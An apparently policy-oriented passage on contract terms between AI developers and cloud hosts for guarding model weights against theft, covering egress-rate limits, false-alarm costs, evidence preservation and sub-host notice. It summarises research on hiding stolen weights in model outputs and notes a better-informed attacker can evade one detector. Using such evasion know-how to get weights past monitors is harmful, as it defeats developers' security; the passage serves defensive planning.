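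The host can still see that someone has entered a machine, how much data has left it, and who has opened the rack. The developer can give the host a list of machines to treat as holding weights, without describing their contents, and suspected access to any of them would then trigger the time limit. The developer monitors activity inside the encrypted area and keeps the records of requests for encryption keys.

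The Carnegie Endowment found no widely accepted way of dividing such duties between cloud companies and customers, and recommends that contracts include a matrix showing who must tell whom. It cites guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, under which the provider leads the response to a fault in its own platform and the customer leads for its own application. Both investigate when a customer rents basic machines and the source is unclear. In that case, if model weights are involved, the host should by default cut off access first, since it controls the network, and the two can settle the source afterward.

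#### How fast a terabyte may leave

The containment limit for weights only works alongside an egress limit. The host needs some time to detect a theft and some more to stop it, and the file must not be able to leave in that time. So the fastest safe rate is:

file size ÷ (detection time + containment time)

If the host takes 20 hours to notice an intruder and 4 hours to remove them, the intruder has 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, to copy the weights. Copying one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in that time requires about 93 megabits a second. The limit on outbound traffic should be lower than that, so that the copy is still incomplete when the host cuts the connection.

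| Detection plus containment | Limit for one terabyte | Limit if the thief compresses it to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits a second | 556 megabits a second |
| 4 hours | 556 megabits a second | 139 megabits a second |
| 24 hours | 93 megabits a second | 23 megabits a second |
| 72 hours | 31 megabits a second | 8 megabits a second |
| 3 weeks | 4.4 megabits a second | 1.1 megabits a second |

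The last column matters because a time limit based on the full file can be too loose if an attacker compresses the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows this by modeling how much sooner a smaller file gets out.

The limit also has to leave room for customers' traffic. If each machine sends 40 kilobytes of text a second, about 290 machines fit under 93 megabits a second. A host with a larger service has to detect and stop a theft faster, or divide its machines into groups that an intruder can't easily move between.

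Detection time is the least certain number in the formula, because a host can only guess how long it would take to notice a careful intruder. If surprise tests with a dummy file give poor results, the parties should tighten the egress limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits, so they are practical at frontier scale. The paper also recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request, which would stop an intruder from sending the weights out unprompted.

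#### False alarms and interrupted service

A duty triggered by suspicion will produce false alarms. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion and shutting down the developer's whole service for four hours costs $2 million in lost sales. A shutdown is then worth it if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of stopping a theft. But if one alert a week led to a shutdown, the cost would be $104 million a year, and the shutdowns would have to prevent a theft about every ten years to justify that cost.

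The host can avoid most of this cost by first slowing traffic instead of disconnecting the service. If it limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second while its analysts investigate, an intruder can take at most 18 gigabytes in four hours, or less than 2 per cent of a one-terabyte file. Customers might notice slower answers. The host would disconnect the service only if the analysts found real signs of an intruder or could not rule one out within four hours.

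Better detectors would also help. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested one on attacks that hide stolen data in a model's ordinary answers. An attacker who didn't know the random numbers behind the model's choice of words set off the alarm every time, typically within 15 answers, while comparable innocent traffic never set it off. A better-informed attacker who changed the answers only slightly could avoid detection on some models, so the host still needs the egress limit.

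A false alarm causes much less trouble when the host only has to phone the developer. The contract should protect a host that raises one in good faith from claims for lost service and from any charge for being wrong. If the developer complains about every mistaken call, the host will soon call less often. The host can put alerts that its staff have already explained into a daily summary.

#### Keeping the evidence

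A four-hour limit could tempt a host to wipe a machine, which would destroy evidence, so containment should mean disconnecting the machine without erasing it. The host should leave the machine on until it has copied the memory, because an intruder's programs may exist only there. It should then keep disk images for a fixed period, as the Pentagon requires of its contractors. The developer needs to accept a similar duty for the files it controls, since a frightened developer can also destroy evidence.

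A host may still lose its records, by accident or on purpose, so the contract can set a default for both cases. If the host can't produce egress records for the period of the break-in, the parties treat the weights as copied and the time limit as running from when the records stop. The host then never gains by destroying logs. This default is harsh on an honest host whose logging fails, but the host can protect itself by sending the developer a copy of its logs every day.

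#### When the first alert is at a sub-host

The clock in the table starts with the first alert anywhere in the chain, including at a sub-host that the developer has no contract with. A host could therefore pay for a delay it didn't know about, but it chose the sub-host and can write the same charge into that contract, while the developer could do neither. Similarly, the Department of Veterans Affairs' rules collect its fixed sums from the contractor even when a subcontractor held the breached information.

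A host with one hour to give notice would need to hear from its sub-host within perhaps 30 minutes. A short agreement directly between the developer and the sub-host would get notice to the developer faster. The sub-host would only have to promise to phone the developer, preserve the logs and disconnect listed machines on request, and the developer would promise in return not to sue over service lost as a result.

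Large cloud companies may refuse to sign even that agreement with a developer who is their customer's customer. The developer can then allow the host to store only encrypted weights on those companies' machines, with the key held elsewhere, and to run the model on machines whose owner has agreed to call the developer after a breach.
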